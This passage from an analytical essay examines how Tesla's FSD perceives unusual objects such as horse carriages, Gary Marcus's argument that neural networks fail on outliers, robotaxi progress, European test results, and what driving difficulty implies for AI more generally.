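Elluswamy's team first intended the occupancy network only for fixed things such as walls and trees, and left vehicles and pedestrians to a separate network for moving objects. They changed this plan because of a pickup truck that looked like a fence. The moving-object network classified the truck correctly while it was driving, but stopped classifying it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes, so neither network covered it. Mannequins and people in Halloween costumes caused similar problems. Elluswamy called sorting them all correctly "an impossible fight to fight", and the team extended the occupancy network to cover everything.

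He also showed a strange-looking vehicle crossing the car's path. The moving-object network could not determine its type, but he argued that this did not matter for controlling the car, because the occupancy network still detected an occupied volume moving at a certain speed. The same reasoning applies to a carriage, or to the overturned trailer that Gary Marcus uses as an example.

Elluswamy said that the visualization did not include these general obstacles. RealRusty's Tesla could therefore have accurately mapped the space the carriage took up while the screen flickered between trucks and pedestrians, but whether it did is unknown. In an August 2022 Twitter thread quoted by Teslarati, Elluswamy wrote that the predictions were already preventing collisions, but he didn't say which countries' cars used them.

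Occupancy also has limits. 42how's *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained* (2022) points out that the network outputs only an approximate shape because the car's computing power and memory are limited. A coarse grid could therefore lose thin parts such as the shafts between a horse and its carriage. Elluswamy said the network can predict what lies behind an obstruction, but it has to learn this from examples, which may not include a horse hidden behind a carriage. A map of occupied space also can't distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block, or a calm horse from a frightened one. Elluswamy acknowledged that adding categories to the map could help with control. The map is almost useless for stop signs, which matter for their meaning rather than the space they fill.

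Some evidence suggests that the approach helps with planning. Tong (2023), in *Scene as Occupancy*, introduced a benchmark called OpenOcc, built on the public driving dataset nuScenes, and reported that using occupancy lowered the collision rate in motion planning by 15% to 58%. But this result comes from recorded drives and covers collisions in general, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement would carry over to objects the network had never seen.

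### Horses and carriages on newer Teslas

Tesla took more than three years to add a horse to its driver display. Earlier software often drew any animal as a dog because Tesla had not trained it to tell animals apart, according to Jones in *Tesla to show new animal visualizations*. Owners began to see a horse in January 2026, with software 2025.45.9 and FSD version 14.2.2.4, according to Tesla Magz's *Tesla FSD now detects and visualizes horses on driver display*. Before then, the display had often shown large animals as dogs or generic vehicles.

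In late 2025, a writer for Teslarati passed an Amish family in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and his Tesla displayed their horse and carriage as a small box truck. He explained that the car picks the closest drawing it has. The new horse drawing may have changed this, since a horse in front of a small truck would represent a carriage fairly well, but none of the reports on the drawing mention carriages. Swiss drivers might see something different anyway. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, cautions that Tesla's European and American software versions are not directly comparable.

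## Gary Marcus's argument from driving errors, and the replies

Tesla dealt with the Burger King sign and the horse one at a time, after drivers had come across them. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, doubts that anyone can make a car safe without a driver in this way. His argument, which he has spread over many essays and interviews, has four steps:

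1. A neural network does well on inputs close to its training examples and becomes unreliable far from them.
2. The world keeps producing situations that are far from any collection of examples.
3. Collecting more examples therefore can't close the gap.
4. A reliable system also needs abstract rules, which apply to a new case whether or not it resembles an old one.

### From verb endings to cars

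Marcus's argument grew out of grammar research in the 1990s, when he and the psychologist Steven Pinker studied how children learn the past tense of English verbs. Some researchers wanted a single neural network to handle every verb by its similarity to others. Marcus and Pinker thought similarity explained irregular forms such as "sang", but that regular verbs needed a rule, "add -ed". The rule works even for a verb nobody has heard before, such as Pinker's "outgorbacheved".

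Marcus then experimented with small three-layer networks, and in 1998 he published an article on why they failed. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he recalls that they generalized a little but made "boneheaded" errors on very simple problems when he pushed them further. He blames what he calls the "localism" of their training. For example, suppose a network is trained to copy rows of four binary digits, and every training row ends in 0. Training adjusts the connections to the fourth output until that output is always 0. If the network then gets 1011, it will probably answer 1010, whereas a one-line program would copy the row correctly.

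Marcus considers this problem inherent, but it depends partly on how engineers build the network. Image networks apply the same filters at every position in the picture, so a network that has learned to find a car on the left can usually find one on the right. The same design would let the network copy the fourth digit correctly.

By 2016 Marcus was applying the argument to cars. In an interview that he quotes in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, he said the cars drove well in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything else they had not seen. He said a person who meets a parade can work out that it's best to stop and wait, even if they haven't seen many parades, while a car might be confused by the mass of people.

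Marcus took the case to a wider public with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), in Nautilus. He mainly disputed the hope that AI would keep improving as companies gave it more data and bigger networks. He thought the self-driving industry had largely bet its money on that hope. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on variables. For instance, the rule x = y + 2 works for any value of y, even an unfamiliar one. Part of his evidence was a 2021 competition in the computer game NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for every game. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

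A month later Marcus was more cautious. He told Hendrix (2022), in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, that training data might never include the oddest cases, but that this was "an empirical question". His claim about data is therefore a prediction that later events can count against. He also said that by a wall he meant a serious obstacle, and that deep learning was still making steady progress.

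### The held stop sign, the parked jet and the overturned trailer

In Nautilus, Marcus's example of an outlier, his term for these unfamiliar cases, is a Tesla in FSD mode that came upon a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. According to Marcus, the car didn't recognize the person, whom the sign partly hid, or the sign, which was out of its usual place, and the driver had to take over. He told Hendrix that Tesla had trained the system on pictures of people and of stop signs, but not of people carrying stop signs. That is a reasonable guess, though he cites no data from Tesla to support it. His essays on outliers don't use the Burger King sign, the moon or the carriage.

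In mid-2022 Marcus cited a stranger case in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. A Tesla Model Y had hit a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport after someone "summoned" the car, meaning told it to drive itself over. He treats the crash as a failure to handle the unexpected. But the letter doesn't establish whether the software missed the jet or detected it and misjudged the car's path, so the crash is weak evidence of a perception error.

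The example of the overturned trailer is better supported. In a Wall Street Journal video about crashes, Koopman explained that the system had not been trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer and "just didn't know what it was". He said a person would have recognized that something big was in the road. Marcus concludes that a car needs a general rule, "don't run into big things", which would work for a trailer in any position.

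The rule is sound, but a car must detect something big before it can follow the rule, and these essays don't explain how a rule would help with detection. Tesla's occupancy network comes close to what he wants, because it detects filled space whatever the object is, and it is itself a neural network. The Burger King error is an even bigger problem for his argument, because the car already had a rule, "stop at stop signs", and applied it correctly to a sign that the network had mislabeled. An explicit rule could have helped with the moon, though, such as ignoring any light that doesn't grow as the car approaches.

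### Whether more data can repair the errors

The obvious reply to Marcus is that engineers can collect examples of each failure and retrain the network. Tesla's reported fix for the Burger King sign supports this, and the company can search its fleet of cars for more examples. In response, Marcus wrote in August 2023, after a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco, that "there's always something new" however much data the systems train on.

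An invented example shows how this could be true even if every repair works. Suppose there are a million kinds of rare event, and each occurs once in a billion miles. The car then meets one rare event per thousand miles on average. If engineers repair a thousand kinds, they remove 0.1% of the events, and the car goes about 1,001 miles between events instead of 1,000.

But a large fleet would soon do better than a thousand repairs. If each kind of event occurs once every R miles on average, a fleet that drives M miles encounters about 1 − e^(−M/R) of the kinds at least once. Owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it presented for European approval. The table compares a million kinds of event with a billion much rarer kinds.

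| | A million kinds | A billion kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs | once in a billion miles | once in a trillion miles |
| All kinds together | one event per 1,000 miles | one event per 1,000 miles |
| Kinds met in 6.5 billion miles | 99.8% | 0.65% |
| Driving needed to meet 90% of the kinds | 2.3 billion miles | 2.3 trillion miles |

If there were a million kinds of unusual event, Tesla's fleet would already have met nearly all of them, and Marcus would be wrong about data. He would be right for any fleet that exists today if there were a billion. A passenger couldn't tell which was true, because either way there would be one event per thousand miles. Some kinds are surely more common than others, so the first repairs would remove more errors than later ones.

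How much each repair covers matters just as much. If retraining on one kind of event also fixed 500 related kinds, a thousand repairs could remove half of the million. For example, training on pictures of people holding stop signs might also help a network recognize people holding yield signs or shovels. Marcus's argument depends on such repairs being narrow, and his evidence for that comes mostly from small networks and single anecdotes.

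Some repairs don't work at all. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from camera images to driving, because it is hard to work out which new data will correct a bad behavior. He admits that the cause is still uncertain. Marcus had made a similar complaint in his letter to Musk, comparing the work to whack-a-mole because solving one problem often creates another.

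Karpathy, who left Tesla in 2022, took a position between the two sides in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described progress as a "march of nines", in which going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. He guessed that Tesla went through two or three nines in his five years there, and said that self-driving was "not even near done". This is close to Marcus's view of the difficulty, but Karpathy still expected Tesla's approach to scale well. If each nine takes the same work, a car that fails once in a thousand miles is three nines away from failing once in a million. Closing that gap would be slow and expensive, but it would not require a new kind of AI.

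### Driverless cars since 2022

In the 2022 letter, Marcus guaranteed Musk that "you won't be shipping level 5 self-driving cars this year or next". A Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could, in any conditions, without human help. He was right by a wide margin. Tesla still classes FSD as Level 2, which requires a supervising driver, though it argues that the level reflects who is responsible, not how capable the software is. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, also stresses that a car with the system "is not self-driving". But the correct forecast is weak evidence for Marcus's theory, because anyone who thought that rare cases were merely slow to fix would have made the same one.

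His prediction about the industry has held up less well. In *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, he wrote that people would probably see the industry as an "epic fail" within a few years. General Motors did give up on its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, but Waymo kept carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and Koopman wrote in 2026 that robotaxi companies were expanding to more vehicles and cities.

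These cars still depend on remote assistants, who can help when the software can't confidently identify something, such as whether a traffic light is red. Koopman sees nothing wrong with this if companies do it safely, but he doesn't think robotaxis are viable for general use without it. He also points out that the software has to detect when it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar things. A car that confidently classified the moon as a traffic light would not request help.

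Marcus calls such cars "remotely-assisted" and regards this as driver assistance from someone outside the car. The label is fair for a car that needs help every few miles, as he believed many did, but would be misleading for one that needs it once a week. He complained that companies didn't publish how often their cars needed help. Without that figure, it's hard to say how much of the rare-event problem the software has solved and how much the staff are handling.

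Tesla's own numbers need similar care. In June 2026, CleanTechnica (2026) quoted a commentator who warned that most of the company's "robotaxi" miles came from about 500 cars with human drivers in the San Francisco area. By September Tesla was rolling out its Cybercab robotaxi, which regulators were already investigating.

### Tesla's end-to-end network in Europe

Tesla has done the opposite of what Marcus recommends. It now describes the core of FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving, and it told European regulators that this made the system incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". If Marcus is right, a system with so few explicit rules should do badly on unfamiliar roads.

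Tesla tested it on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June and November 2025, and says it had not trained the network on any of them. The car passed a test if it handled a feature of the route, such as a roundabout or a crosswalk, without the safety driver stepping in. It passed 97.5% of 34,024 tests at traffic lights and 92.9% of 2,707 at stop signs, so the driver intervened at about one light in 40 and one stop sign in 14. Tesla classed none of these failures as safety-critical.

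The results show generalization to new cities, which counts against a strict reading of Marcus's argument. They are less informative about rare events. Tesla drove the six routes 611 times in total, so the cars passed the same signs repeatedly. On one route, the daytime figures are consistent with six stop signs passed 97 times each, with 69 failures. Tesla also counted interventions only at features it had chosen beforehand, so braking for a restaurant sign between them would not have counted as a failure. The figures also don't separate misread signs from bad driving decisions.

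Tesla also reports about a million miles of European driving without a collision caused by FSD. By the usual statistical rule, no collisions in a million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to three per million. Europeans driving newer Teslas manually had between 0.5 and 1.9 minor collisions per million miles, depending on the type of road. So this record can't show that FSD is safer than these drivers, even without accounting for the trained driver on board.

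Besides using Tesla's figures, RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The trade site newmobility.news reported that Dutch testing had found FSD unreliable at detecting motorcyclists. That is hard to attribute to rarity, since motorcycles are common on European roads.

A Belgian road-safety group found that FSD also often failed at an ordinary task, keeping to the speed limit. In July 2026 the group drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days. The results, published in September as johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), show that in the Brussels region the car broke the limit on 55% of the stretches it drove in 30 km/h zones, averaging 44 km/h on those stretches. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, adds that the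 screen displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones, and that the car didn't indicate the correct limit in any of six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids overtaking cyclists.

In many cases the car recognized the 30 km/h sign correctly and then displayed 50, though headlines described this as misreading speed limits. Perhaps the software lost track of the zone and fell back on a default, but the group could only observe the car from outside. Some of the speeding may have been intentional, since Tesla had asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected limit to match surrounding traffic, but that wouldn't explain why the screen showed the wrong number.

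The Belgian results support Marcus's case for explicit rules more than his claim about outliers. Zones with a 30 km/h limit are common, and a conventional program could easily store the limit until the car passes the sign that ends the zone. By contrast, a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, called it "a learning system" that adapts over time. The spokesperson also said that the driver remained fully responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

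American investigations don't settle the question either. The road safety regulator's October 2025 investigation concerns traffic violations, and a car can run a red light after classifying it correctly. Landymore also mentions several deadly collisions involving FSD, but he doesn't attribute them to perception errors.

### From driving to AI in general

In *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, Marcus argues that if driving is still so hard after more than $100 billion of investment, artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't be close. He defines AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Driving should be one of its easier tasks, in his view, because engineers build roads much the same way from town to town, while every home a domestic robot might enter is different.

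By that definition, a system that can't learn to drive reliably isn't AGI. But failure at driving doesn't tell us how soon AI will master anything else, and AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in driving. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

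No training data could have contained a proof that nobody had found, so it is hard to maintain that neural networks fail whenever they meet something unfamiliar. Even if each step resembled known mathematics and only the combination was new, the same is true of the person holding a stop sign, which Marcus counts as an outlier.

A better reason why success in mathematics might not carry over to driving is that a system searching for a proof can fail many times without harm. If each attempt had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 5,000 independent attempts would produce at least one success 99.3% of the time, and the proof checker Lean would reject the failures. A car gets one attempt at each intersection, and nothing like Lean can check its decision first.

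The proof is also compatible with Marcus's theory. Lean is a symbolic system, so he could count Claude working with Lean as a hybrid of the kind he has long recommended. In Nautilus he counted AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a classical search method. This reply would preserve his case for symbols but weaken his forecast. He told Musk that AI would probably fail in unexpected situations until there was "a real revolution", and proof checkers already existed.

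In the same letter, he offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029. Marcus would lose if a single system managed at least three of them. One is to translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The Riemann proof makes that prediction look much less safe, although one long proof doesn't show that AI can translate arbitrary ones. Two others concern understanding films and novels, and another is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The last, to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, is the closest of the five to driving.
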